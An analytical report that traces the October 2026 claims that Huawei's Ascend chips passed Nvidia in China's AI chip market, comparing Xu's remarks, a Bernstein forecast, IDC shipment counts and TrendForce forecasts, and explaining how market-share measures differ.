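# Huawei's reported lead over Nvidia in China's AI chip market, October 2026

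## The chips, the sellers and what a market share measures

In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters that the company's Ascend chips had passed Nvidia's in China, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). On 8 October, Jin (2026) put Huawei's share of the Chinese AI chip market at 50% and Nvidia's at 8% in *Дозапрещались*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Within a week, the research firm IDC put Nvidia ahead, with 34% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 to Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

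Huawei leads Nvidia by 42 percentage points in one set of figures and trails by six in the other. The two sets contradict each other only if they measure the same thing over the same months, and "share of the AI chip market" can mean several things.

### What an AI chip does

A computer stores an AI model as a very long list of numbers called parameters. Using the model means multiplying those numbers with the user's input, layer after layer, billions of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at once, while an AI accelerator, or AI chip, has thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and manufacturers rate their chips by how many they perform per second.

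Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). They descend from chips that drew the images in video games, which takes much the same arithmetic as AI. Huawei designed its Ascend chips for AI from the start and calls them neural processing units (NPUs). The distinction matters less to buyers than speed, price and software, but IDC reports GPUs and non-GPU accelerators separately.

AI chips are used for training and inference. In training, a computer runs examples through an unfinished model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A large training run is one job that thousands of chips have to do in step, so a slow or faulty chip holds up the rest. Inference consists of millions of small jobs that an operator can spread over chips of different makes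 and ages, so weaker chips can still be useful. Huawei sells its current generation in two versions. Media OutReach Newswire quotes Xu as saying that the Ascend 950PR is mainly for inference and the 950DT mainly for training, with large-scale supply of the 950DT systems not due until the end of 2026 or early 2027.

Arithmetic speed alone is a poor guide to how good a chip is, because the parameters have to reach the arithmetic units from memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, on a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 4 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To produce one token (a word or a piece of one) a simple model uses every parameter once, at about two operations apiece:

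- arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1,000 trillion a second = 0.14 milliseconds
- reading: 70 billion bytes ÷ 4 trillion a second = 17.5 milliseconds

Reading the parameters takes 125 times as long as the arithmetic. For a single user, doubling a chip's memory bandwidth (the rate at which it reads) would nearly halve the wait, while doubling its arithmetic speed would make no noticeable difference. Operators use the chip more efficiently by answering many users together, since one pass through the parameters serves them all. In theory, the arithmetic takes as long as the reading at about 125 simultaneous requests, but each request also has its own working data to fetch, which changes that number. Training handles examples in large batches, so arithmetic speed matters more there.

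This is why accelerator makers pay heavily for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. It is also why Nvidia's H20 found buyers. Nvidia made the H20 for China under US export rules. The chip had a fraction of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best products of the time, but its fast memory kept it useful for inference. Huawei has trouble getting enough HBM. The research group Epoch AI projects that memory supply will limit Huawei's output until about 2028, when the speed of each chip will start to matter more.

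### From die to cluster

A chip factory prints circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts it into pieces called dies. The manufacturer packages one or more processor dies with memory and sells the result as a card, the unit used in most shipment figures. A server typically holds eight cards alongside ordinary processors, and a cluster is many servers connected by a fast network.

Clusters are needed because the largest AI models no longer fit in one card's memory. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, told the reporters at Xu's session that today's foundation models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up 5,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 36 of them could hold the model with almost no room left for working data. Training needs several times as much memory.

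Cards that share a model have to exchange results constantly, and they sit idle while they wait for each other. Huawei addresses this with the SuperPoD, which it defines as a single logical machine made up of many physical ones. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 Ascend processors. Xu argued that Huawei beats Nvidia at connecting processors. In the Chinese transcript, 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu says Nvidia's 72-processor rack transfers data at 1.8 terabytes a second inside the rack and 0.2 between racks, compared with up to 0.8 between racks for Huawei. Xu chose this comparison as a competitor of Nvidia, and it covers the links but not the chips they connect.

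Xu also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with 384 Ascend 910C processors each. Each 910C contains two dies, so the same deliveries can be counted as more than 1,000 machines, 384,000 cards or 768,000 dies. Comparing Huawei's dies with Nvidia's cards would double Huawei's apparent sales.

### Three ways to state a share

A market share is one seller's sales divided by all sellers' sales in the same place and period. Sales can be measured in cards, money or computing power (the number of cards multiplied by the speed of each).

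Suppose only two companies, Alder and Birch, sell AI cards in a country. Alder sells 600 cards at $10,000 each, and each card can do 400 trillion operations a second. Birch sells 400 cards at $20,000 each, and each can do 1,000 trillion. Birch's government then bans exports of that card, so Birch instead sells 400 of a weakened version that has a price of $12,000 and can do 150 trillion operations a second.

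| Share by | Alder | Birch (full card) | Alder | Birch (weakened card) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Revenue | 43% | 57% | 56% | 44% |
| Computing power | 37.5% | 62.5% | 80% | 20% |

Alder sells more cards than Birch in both cases. When Birch sells its full card, it earns more revenue than Alder and supplies most of the computing power. When Birch sells the weakened card, it trails on every measure, and Alder supplies four times as much computing power, although each company sells as many cards as before. A share of cards sold is therefore a poor guide to computing power unless the reader knows which cards were sold. That is a serious gap in the real figures, because IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% share, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an account on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

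The table's measure of computing power counts only arithmetic. If Birch's weakened card kept its fast memory, as the H20 did, Birch would do much better in a comparison by memory bandwidth, which would be fairer for some inference work.

The right measure depends on the question. Investors care about revenue. Estimating how much AI a country can train or run requires figures for computing power, covering both the accelerators already at work there (the installed base) and the latest half-year's sales. A company can lead in new shipments for some time while its rival's older accelerators still do most of the computing.

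Headlines also differ in which companies they compare. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put Chinese chips at more than half the market in July. That figure covers all Chinese makers, including Alibaba and Cambricon, and is easy to misremember as Huawei's share alone.

### Who sells, who makes and who counts

Nvidia, of Santa Clara, California, designs accelerators and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. It earns most of its money from data centres. Customers stay with Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the software programmers use to work with its chips. Huawei's counterpart is CANN. Liao admitted at the September session that Ascend's first obstacle had been software, because academic researchers had grown up with CUDA. As a listed company, Nvidia must publish its revenue every quarter.

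Huawei makes telecommunications equipment, phones and other products, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs its processors. Huawei sells its Ascend AI chips mostly inside servers and larger systems, and because it is not listed on a stock market, it does not have to report chip sales separately. Outsiders' estimates of its chip sales are therefore much less reliable than their estimates of Nvidia's.

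HiSilicon has no factories for advanced chips, so it depends on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Huawei's main foundry is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), of Shanghai. SMIC also makes Huawei's smartphone processors, according to Fortune (2024), which warned that strong demand for the AI chips could limit phone production.

The firms that measure market share are businesses too, and their customers influence what they count. IDC sells market data, reports and advice, largely to technology companies that want to compare themselves with competitors. It covers many products. For example, IDC (2026) estimated that about 66 million smartphones were shipped in China in the second quarter of 2026, and that the top six vendors together had about 96% of the market. IDC's basic unit is the shipment, a product that has left the vendor,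 whether or not anyone has used it yet.

Bernstein is a global equity research and brokerage firm (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). It earns its money from professional investors, who pay for its research and trade through it. These investors buy shares based on what they expect a company to earn, so Bernstein's analysts publish forecasts alongside their estimates of past sales. Other people may then repeat a forecast without saying that it is a forecast.

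TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, makes forecasts and sells subscriptions to data on electronics prices and supply, especially for memory chips. *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (MPAK, 2026) reported in August that TrendForce expected Nvidia and its American rival AMD to end 2026 with a combined 10% of China's AI market.

All three firms keep their detailed work for paying clients. The public mostly sees journalists' summaries, which leave out the definitions. IDC's count, for example, became public as a report "seen by Reuters".

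Governments also distort this market. Washington bans Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips in China and requires licences for others, while Beijing has pushed agencies and companies towards domestic chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Chinese companies also need approval to import the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). A drop in Nvidia's share is therefore weak evidence about which chips Chinese engineers would choose.

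### The checks to make

Anyone who wants to know whether Huawei has passed Nvidia has to work through the following, roughly in this order:

1. Find out who first published each figure, what period it covers, and whether it is a count or a forecast.
2. Compare cards with cards, over the same months.
3. Do the same for revenue, and watch for Huawei sales that include whole servers where Nvidia's include only chips.
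4. Look for Nvidia chips that the sales figures miss, such as smuggled cards and cards that Chinese companies rent abroad.
5. Separate Huawei from the other Chinese makers.
6. Convert the cards into computing power, model by model where possible.
7. Ask what buyers use each company's chips for, training or inference.
8. Test Huawei's claimed sales against the number of dies and the amount of HBM that it could have obtained.
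9. Establish why Nvidia's sales fell, because a ban, a boycott and a better rival would all produce the same percentage.

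## Tracing the claim and the 50% and 8% figures

### What Xu told the reporters

Eric Xu made the claim in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. He and Liao Heng were promoting Peerium, Huawei's new design for making up to a million processors work as one computer, and took questions from reporters. One reporter asked whether Huawei would sell the Atlas 950 SuperPoD abroad, in which markets, what its market share in China was, and what Xu thought of China's push to make its own chips. Xu answered the market share question in two sentences. In the English summary that Huawei released through Media OutReach Newswire on 30 September, he says it is "pretty hard to collect data" on Nvidia's share in China, then adds, "based on the data we have collected, Ascend has surpassed NVIDIA."

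The reporter had asked for figures, but Xu gave no percentage and didn't say which months the data covered or whether Huawei was comparing cards, revenue or computing power. The claim would be true whether Huawei led by one percentage point or by 42. IDC's count contradicts it if Xu meant cards shipped in the first half of 2026, but not if Xu meant revenue or the summer months.

The remark about collecting data matters because any Nvidia cards that Huawei failed to count would make its own position look better than it was. Huawei knows how many Ascend cards it has sold, so nearly all the uncertainty is about Nvidia's cards, some of which reach China through channels that leave no public record.

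Huawei's claim is also weaker in Chinese. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), a Chinese summary of the session published on 7 October, has Xu referring to the data "we are able to count" and describing Ascend's lead with the words 应该已经超过了. The first two characters mean "should", as in "the train should have left by now", and mark an inference, so "has probably passed" would be a fair translation. The business news outlet Jiemian had run the same text a day earlier as *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (界面新闻, 2026). Its headline puts Ascend ahead without "should", although the quotation in the article includes the word.

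Another Chinese transcript, published by 芯智讯 on 2 October, is almost certainly a translation of Huawei's English release, because one of its sentences contains the English word "infrastructure" in the middle of the Chinese. It has no "should", which matches the firmer English wording, but it isn't independent evidence of what Xu said.

The English and Chinese texts, both presumably from Huawei, differ on how sure Xu was. If Xu answered in Chinese, the English translators probably dropped the hedge. Huawei's staff may also have added it to the Chinese text after the English version made headlines. In either case, the weaker wording is safer to rely on, because Huawei let it stand in its home market.

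### How the claim picked up its numbers

The Register, a British technology news site, covered the session on 30 September. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian summary of that coverage from 2 October, puts Ascend ahead of Nvidia "in sales". The wording seems to come from The Register, whose article URL contains "AI chip sales top Nvidia in China". The change is small, since most people would understand market share as a share of sales, but Xu had not specified that measure. ServerNews kept Xu's warning about the data and printed no market-share percentages.

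Those figures appeared a day later, on 3 October, in *华为：昇腾AI芯片中国份额已超过英伟达* (2026), a post by 快科技, a Chinese technology site also known as MyDrivers. It is the earliest known page with all four figures, which give Huawei 50% of the Chinese market and Nvidia 8% now, compared with 3% and 95% in 2022. The post omits Xu's warning about the data.

快科技 credited the 50% and 8% to "institutional statistics" and to data newly released at Huawei Connect, but named no institution or document. It didn't mention The Register, and nearly everything else in the post could have come from Huawei's release, so the order of the dates is the only evidence connecting the post to The Register. 凤凰网 carried the post on a platform for outside contributors, with a notice that it only stores what they upload, and no editor there vouched for the numbers.

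The link from 快科技 to iXBT is much firmer. Jin listed MyDrivers as the only source for the iXBT article of 8 October, published three weeks after Xu's two sentences, and the sentences with the figures are close to a word-for-word translation. However, the Chinese word for "institution", 机构, can be singular or plural, so 快科技 may have meant a single firm. Jin wrote "various organisations", and a Russian reader would reasonably have taken the figures for a consensus. Jin also added that US export restrictions were the main cause of the reversal.

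快科技 ran the story again on 30 November, presenting it as recent news. It described Xu's data as Huawei's internal "full-coverage" statistics, although Xu had told reporters the data was patchy, and it dropped the 50% and 8% figures without explanation. It also quoted Xu as describing China's chip supply chain as already fully self-sufficient, whereas in Huawei's own text Xu calls this a goal that China will reach sooner or later. 快科技's paraphrases are unreliable, which is a reason to doubt its October post as well.

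快科技 wrote that Huawei released the figures at its conference. Huawei's press release of 17 September, distributed by Media OutReach Newswire, is about Peerium and contains no market shares. The published English and Chinese summaries of the question session contain no market-share percentages either. The figures could still have been on a slide in a keynote speech, but it would have been strange for Huawei to show them on stage and for Xu to tell a reporter who asked for exactly this information at the same event that the data were hard to collect.

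### Bernstein's forecast

A better candidate for the source of the figures is a forecast by Bernstein, the brokerage firm. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported it on 5 December 2025. Bernstein expected Huawei to have roughly 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, AMD about 12% and Nvidia 8%.

Both of 快科技's current figures therefore match Bernstein's for the same companies, country and year. Other analysts might easily have reached a round number like Huawei's 50%, but Nvidia's 8% is more distinctive, and an independent count would have had to arrive at both. IDC's count was far from both. The timing also points to a forecast. 快科技 compared its figures with 2022's and wrote of a reversal in four years, which suggests that they covered all of 2026, and nobody could have counted the full year's sales by 3 October.

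This is strong evidence, though not proof, that 快科技 or a source it copied reported a forecast as an actual result. 快科技 never named the institution it cited, and another firm may have published the same two figures. A Huawei slide showing the figures would not change this conclusion much, since Bernstein's forecast would be the most likely source for the slide too.

The mistake may have been quite small. If the unnamed institution was Bernstein and the "data" from Huawei Connect was Xu's remark, 快科技's sentence had two real sources, one for the numbers and one for the claim that Huawei was ahead. The only error would be the verb 已达 ("has reached"), since Bernstein had only expected the share to reach 50%. A headline like TMTPost's could easily lead to this error. "To Shrink to 8% by 2026" was clearly about the future in December 2025, but someone who read it in October 2026 could take it for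 a description of the present.

Forecasts and results differ especially widely in this market because so much depends on governments. According to ServerNews, the Trump administration decided at the end of 2025, around the time of Bernstein's forecast, to allow H200 sales. Forecasting Nvidia's 2026 share then meant guessing what Washington would permit and how many of the permitted chips Beijing would let Chinese companies buy. The 8% figure reflects what Bernstein's analysts expected from the two governments at least as much as what they thought of Huawei's chips.

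Unlike some other coverage, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in June 2026 correctly presented the 8% and 50% figures as predictions for 2026. The story also quoted Antonia Hmaidi, who studies semiconductors at Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies. Hmaidi said Nvidia had "definitely lost significant ground to Huawei" and that Huawei now led in China. This supports Xu's ranking, since at least one outside specialist had put Huawei ahead almost three months before Xu did. However, the story gives no data for Hmaidi's judgement, and Hmaidi may have had Bernstein's estimates in mind.

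### Two versions of 2025

Bernstein's figures for 2026 are the same in both reports. Its figures for 2025 are not:

| Share of China's AI chip market | TMTPost, December 2025 | ABC News, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | about 66% | not given |
| Nvidia, 2025 | about 54% | about 40% |
| Huawei, 2025 | not given | about the same as Nvidia |
| Nvidia, 2026 (forecast) | 8% | around 8% |
| Huawei, 2026 (forecast) | roughly 50% | about 50% |

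Rounding can't explain the difference between the two sets of figures. If Nvidia had 54% of the market in 2025, all other sellers together had 46%, so Huawei could not have drawn level. Xu's claim is more surprising on the December figures, which put Huawei behind Nvidia in 2025, than on the later ones, which put the two companies about even. If they were about even, Huawei needed only a slightly better year than Nvidia to be ahead by September.

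The change seems to have happened within six weeks. On 16 January 2026, Li already reported a new Bernstein estimate in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, published in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. The simplest explanation is that Bernstein revised its figure for 2025 after the year ended.

By 5 December, eleven months of 2025 had passed. If Bernstein had already counted those months and found Nvidia at 54%, a December with no Nvidia sales would have lowered the figure for the year only to 49.5% (54% × 11/12, assuming that every month's market was the same size). If Bernstein's data instead stopped at the end of September and it had assumed Nvidia would keep its share, a last quarter with no Nvidia sales would have lowered the figure to 40.5% (54% × 3/4). Late data could therefore account for the whole drop, but only if Nvidia's sales in China had almost stopped that autumn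 or Bernstein had also corrected the earlier months.

Bernstein might instead have changed what it was measuring, for instance from cards to revenue, or which companies' chips it included. Neither TMTPost nor ABC News gives the unit. The unchanged 2026 figures of 8% and 50% fit poorly with a simple revision, because an analyst who cuts Nvidia's 2025 share by 14 points would normally look again at the 2026 forecast. Bernstein may have had reasons to keep them, or the Associated Press may have put a new estimate next to an old forecast. A revision is still the best guess, but none of the three reports confirms it.

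### The 95% and the 3%

Nvidia's 95% probably comes from its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In an Associated Press interview that ABC News quoted in June, he recalled that "we had about 95% market share" before US export controls shut the company out of China. Huang knows Nvidia's sales very well but its competitors' sales less well. He also had a reason to choose a high number, because he went on to argue in the same answer that Nvidia should be free to compete abroad, and a large lost share makes the controls look costly.

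Huang didn't attach a year to the 95%. 快科技 assigned it to 2022, which makes sense if Huang meant the period before Washington's first broad controls on AI chips, in October of that year. Washington then tightened the rules in stages and halted sales of the H20 in 2025. Huang is less likely to have meant the months before that later ban, because 95% is far above Bernstein's estimate of 66% for 2024.

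Even with the right date, the 95% and 8% figures are hard to compare. The 95% is a seller's recollection and the 8% is a brokerage's forecast, and they may not use the same unit or the same definition of an AI chip. Nobody measured the 87-point fall in Jin's headline. Bernstein's series, from 66% in 2024 to 54% or 40% in 2025, is better evidence of Nvidia's decline because it at least comes from one firm. It also shows that Nvidia had lost considerable market share before 2026 began.

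Jin wrote that Huawei's share had grown from 3% to 50% in four years. The 50% was in all likelihood a forecast, and the 3% has no known origin. 快科技 named no separate source for it, Huang's quoted remarks contain no figure for Huawei, and the published accounts of Bernstein's estimates go back only to 2024. If Nvidia really had 95% of the market, Huawei could have had at most 5%, so 3% is possible, but there is no other support for it.

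### Testing a share figure

Anyone could have stopped the spread of these numbers early by asking where they came from and whether they were counts or forecasts. The same questions are useful for checking other claims about Huawei, including one from earlier in 2026 that gave it a 60% share.

Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* has a headline in which Huawei's AI share is "To Reach 60% This Year", but the Financial Times report it quotes uses the 60% for sales growth. The Financial Times expected Huawei to take the largest share of the market, with sales rising by at least 60%. An earlier ServerNews headline also gave 60% as the growth in Huawei's revenue from AI chips.

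Growth and share are easy to mix up because both are percentages, but one doesn't determine the other. Suppose that Huawei had 40% of the market by revenue in 2025 and increased its sales by 60%. Its new share would depend on how fast the whole market grew:

- no growth: 64%
- growth of 28%: 50%
- growth of 100%: 32%

In the last case, Huawei would sell 60% more and still lose share. One company's growth rate can't show how its share changed without a figure for the rest of the market.

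On 15 September, two days before Xu met the reporters, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gave roughly 60% as Huawei's projected share of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. The number matches the one in Wccftech's headline, though Hart may have had another source. Anyone relying on it should first find an analyst who forecast a 60% share rather than a 60% rise in sales.

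## Counting the cards shipped

Reuters obtained IDC's count for January to June 2026 and reported it on 13 October. The fullest public account of that story is 劉 (2026), *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. IDC counted 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China over the six months. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

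Nvidia therefore led by 106,000 cards, or 5.3 percentage points (the rounded shares of 34% and 28% differ by six). IDC presumably has to estimate part of Huawei's unpublished sales, and counting errors could matter with a gap that small. The two companies would be level if IDC had counted 53,000 Nvidia cards too many and 53,000 Huawei cards too few, an error of less than 9% in each figure.

IDC's count could not plausibly be wrong by enough to fit the shares iXBT printed, 50% for Huawei and 8% for Nvidia. In a market of 2.008 million cards, those shares would be about a million Huawei cards and 161,000 Nvidia cards. IDC would have had to miss over 40% of Huawei's cards and count each Nvidia card four times.

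Another newsroom besides Reuters saw IDC's data. 母, in the Chinese newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily*, gives the same totals and adds a card count for Alibaba's chip unit that is missing from summaries of the Reuters story. The matching totals are good evidence that journalists copied IDC's numbers correctly, but not that IDC counted correctly. The newspaper described Huawei as almost neck and neck with Nvidia, which is generous to Huawei, since Nvidia had shipped nearly 19% more cards.

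The figures for both companies appear to be in cards. The Reuters text on IDC's 2025 count, published in Khaleej Times, puts Huawei's 812,000 units at about half of the 1.65 million cards that Chinese makers shipped, which is possible only if Huawei's units are cards too. The text calls Huawei's products "AI chips" and the market total "cards", but this probably doesn't mean that IDC counted Huawei's dies.

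What IDC counted as an Nvidia card is much less clear. IDC didn't say whether the 678,000 included the advanced B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026). Jensen Huang said in May that Nvidia's share in China was "zero". Nvidia had officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If so, most of IDC's 678,000 cards either reached China some other way or were products Huang wasn't thinking of.

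### GPUs and other accelerators

IDC split the market into 991,000 GPUs, down 26% from a year earlier, and 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, up nearly 80%. Non-GPU cards outnumbered GPUs for the first time, and Huawei shipped 56% of the non-GPU cards.

Some Chinese companies make GPUs, so the market doesn't divide neatly into American GPUs and Chinese alternatives. Nvidia's 678,000 cards were only 68% of the GPUs that IDC counted. AMD and Chinese designers such as MetaX must have shipped most or all of the other 313,000. Working back from IDC's percentages, Nvidia had shipped about 1.21 million of 1.34 million GPUs a year earlier, or 90%. Nvidia therefore also lost share to other GPU makers, and treating the GPU total as Nvidia's would understate its decline.

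劉 writes that Huawei and three other Chinese makers had 95% of the non-GPU market, but the shares and card counts reported for those four companies add up to 88% at most. IDC may have calculated the 95% from a different base, such as Chinese non-GPU cards only. The totals for Huawei and Nvidia don't depend on the 95% figure.

### The half-year that the comparison skips

Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, with much of the growth in the second half of 2025. Shipments for those six months can be calculated by subtracting the first-half figures from IDC's full-year count, which Reuters reported in April. IDC counted about 4 million cards in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia (55%) and 812,000 from Huawei (20%).

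| Cards shipped in China | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers | about 1.90 million | about 2.10 million | 2.008 million |
| Nvidia | about 1.21 million (64%) | about 990,000 (47%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | about 305,000 (16%) | about 507,000 (24%) | 572,000 (28%) |

Only the last column comes directly from IDC. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, so its figure for early 2025 is 678,000 divided by 0.56. The market total for early 2025 is calculated in the same way from the GPU and non-GPU figures. Huawei's figure is given as "just over 300,000", so the table uses 305,000. Subtracting each early 2025 figure from the corresponding total for 2025 gives the middle column.

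Huawei's shipments grew by about two thirds from the first half of 2025 to the second, then by 13% in the first half of 2026. Part of the slowdown may be seasonal, if Chinese buyers take more deliveries late in the year, but three half-years are too few to check that. The annual comparison shows growth of close to 90%, far above Huawei's latest pace.

The 13% growth figure is fairly uncertain. Chinese accounts give Huawei's early 2025 shipments as 30多万, which can mean anything between 300,000 and 400,000. If the number was 350,000, Huawei shipped 462,000 in the second half of 2025, and its shipments then grew by 24%. IDC may also have revised its 2025 figures between April and October, in which case the subtraction mixes two versions of the data. On any of these assumptions, Huawei grew much more slowly in early 2026 than the annual comparison implies.

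The table also shows that Huawei caught up mainly because Nvidia shipped fewer cards. Nvidia's lead shrank by about 376,000 cards between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Nvidia's decline accounts for 311,000 of that and Huawei's growth for the other 65,000. The total market hardly changed in size, so other makers picked up more of Nvidia's lost volume than Huawei did.

### What a 50% share would take

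Huawei had 28% of the market in the first half of 2026, so it would need a much higher share in the second half to finish the year with 50%. The number of cards this would require depends on the size of the market. 劉 reports that IDC expected total shipments to grow by 19% over the year. That would raise them from about 4 million cards in 2025 to about 4.76 million in 2026, which implies that shipments in the second half would be well above those in the first.

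| If the second half is | Market in 2026 | Huawei must ship from July to December | Compared with its first half | Share of the second-half market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same size as the first | 4.02 million | 1.44 million | 2.5 times | 72% |
| as large as IDC forecast | 4.76 million | 1.81 million | 3.2 times | 66% |

The target gets harder to reach as the market grows, because half of a larger market is more cards. If Huawei grew by another 13% and the market grew as IDC expected, Huawei would end the year with about 26% of the market, slightly less than it had in June.

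IDC's forecast that GPU shipments would fall by 9% in 2026 all but rules out a 50% share for Huawei. Nvidia and AMD shipped about 2.36 million GPUs in China in 2025, so a 9% fall leaves at least 2.15 million. In a market of 4.76 million cards, non-GPU cards could then total at most 2.61 million, of which 1.02 million had shipped by June. That leaves no more than 1.6 million for all makers of non-GPU cards in the second half, but Huawei alone would need to ship 1.81 million to reach 50%.

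The forecast may turn out wrong, but nobody can consistently believe both it and a 50% share for Huawei.

A 50% share for Huawei fits IDC's count if the denominator is cards from Chinese vendors rather than the whole market. According to DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026), Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, and Huawei would account for over half, or a little more than 1.06 million. Huawei had shipped 572,000 by June. In IDC's count for 2025, Huawei had 49% of the cards from Chinese vendors. It is fair to say that Huawei has about half of Chinese vendors' AI chip shipments, but it would need to ship roughly twice as many cards to have half of China's AI chip market.

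### TrendForce's 90%

In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, published on 10 August 2026, TrendForce forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of the country's "high-end AI chip market" that year. Some coverage omitted "high-end". MPAK's iXBT headline refers to the Chinese AI market, and Tom's Hardware refers to the domestic market.

TrendForce had moved a long way in eight months:

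| Forecast for 2026, made in | Foreign makers | Chinese chip suppliers | Chinese internet companies' own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | nearly 30% | about 50% | not given |
| June 2026 | 21% | 56% | 23% |
| August 2026 | about 10% | nearly 90%, apparently including internet companies' own chips | – |

The December figures, from TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), leave about a fifth of the market unassigned, most likely the chips that internet companies such as Baidu design for themselves. Comparing the 50% from December with the 90% from August would therefore exaggerate the change. With those chips included, the Chinese total probably rose from about 70% to 90%.

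Most of the change seems to concern the H200. In December, TrendForce expected Chinese buyers to acquire it aggressively if the newly approved exports went ahead. By August, based on information from its supply chain contacts, it considered H200 shipments into China "highly uncertain".

TrendForce's 90% can't apply to the market that IDC counted. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half, already 14% of the 4.76 million that IDC expected for the whole year. For Nvidia's share to fall to 10%, the market would have to reach 6.78 million cards, about 69% more than in 2025, even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June. Bernstein's forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia would require a market of about 8.5 million cards.

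TrendForce and IDC also disagree about 2025, so their different forecasts can't fully explain the gap. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reports TrendForce's estimate that foreign suppliers had 34% of the "AI server market" that year. In IDC's count, Nvidia and AMD together had 59%.

IDC counts accelerator cards for data centres. TrendForce counts only "high-end" chips or the chips in AI servers, and hasn't said publicly which chips qualify. Its narrower definition must make a large difference to the count. If TrendForce included all 1.65 million of the Chinese cards in IDC's count, foreign makers could have shipped only about 850,000 cards in 2025 for their share to be 34%, whereas IDC counted 2.36 million foreign cards.

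It is odd that a high-end category would exclude so many Nvidia cards, since Nvidia is best known for high-end chips. The exclusion would make sense if Nvidia mostly sold lower-end hardware in China in 2025, or if TrendForce ignored cards that arrived through unofficial channels. TrendForce might also measure servers or money instead of cards. When others use the term "high-end", it certainly excludes many Chinese cards. DIGITIMES's forecast that Chinese high-end shipments would grow by 136% in 2026 implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's figure for all Chinese cards.

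A table in Tom's Hardware obscures the disagreement between IDC and TrendForce. It labels its 2025 shipment figures as TrendForce data, but those for Nvidia, Huawei and AMD are the ones Reuters attributed to IDC in April. A reader would conclude that TrendForce expected foreign makers' share to fall from 59% to 10% in one year, when its own figure for 2025 was 34%.

TrendForce's and IDC's estimates are much closer on growth. TrendForce expected Chinese high-end shipments to rise by more than 83% in 2026, and IDC found that non-GPU shipments rose nearly 80% in the first half. If TrendForce's June and August figures cover the same market, they imply that foreign shipments would fall by about 60% over the year. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments fell 44% in the first half. The two firms differ mainly on how large Nvidia was in this market to begin with.

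Other forecasts for 2026 are far below 90%. Goldman Sachs expected Chinese chips to pass 50% of shipments, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). 母 quotes a Morgan Stanley report of 8 October that put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 45% in 2026, up from 35% in 2025. The definitions differ so much that one firm's forecast is of little use for checking another firm's count.

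### After June

Xu spoke on 17 September, eleven weeks after IDC's period ended, and Huawei could have passed Nvidia in that time. No count of cards shipped after June appears to be public, so the best available test is how much shipments would have had to change for Huawei to pass Nvidia.

In the first half, Nvidia shipped an average of 113,000 cards a month and Huawei 95,000. Huawei would have led in the third quarter if its monthly shipments had risen by 19% or Nvidia's had fallen by 16%, with the other company's unchanged. Neither change is large for this market, where Nvidia's lead had fallen from about 480,000 cards in one half-year to 106,000 in the next. If the lead shrank at a steady rate, it reached zero in late May. The Associated Press story in ABC News, which already had Huawei ahead on 29 June, could therefore have been right about current monthly shipments even though Nvidia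 led for the half-year.

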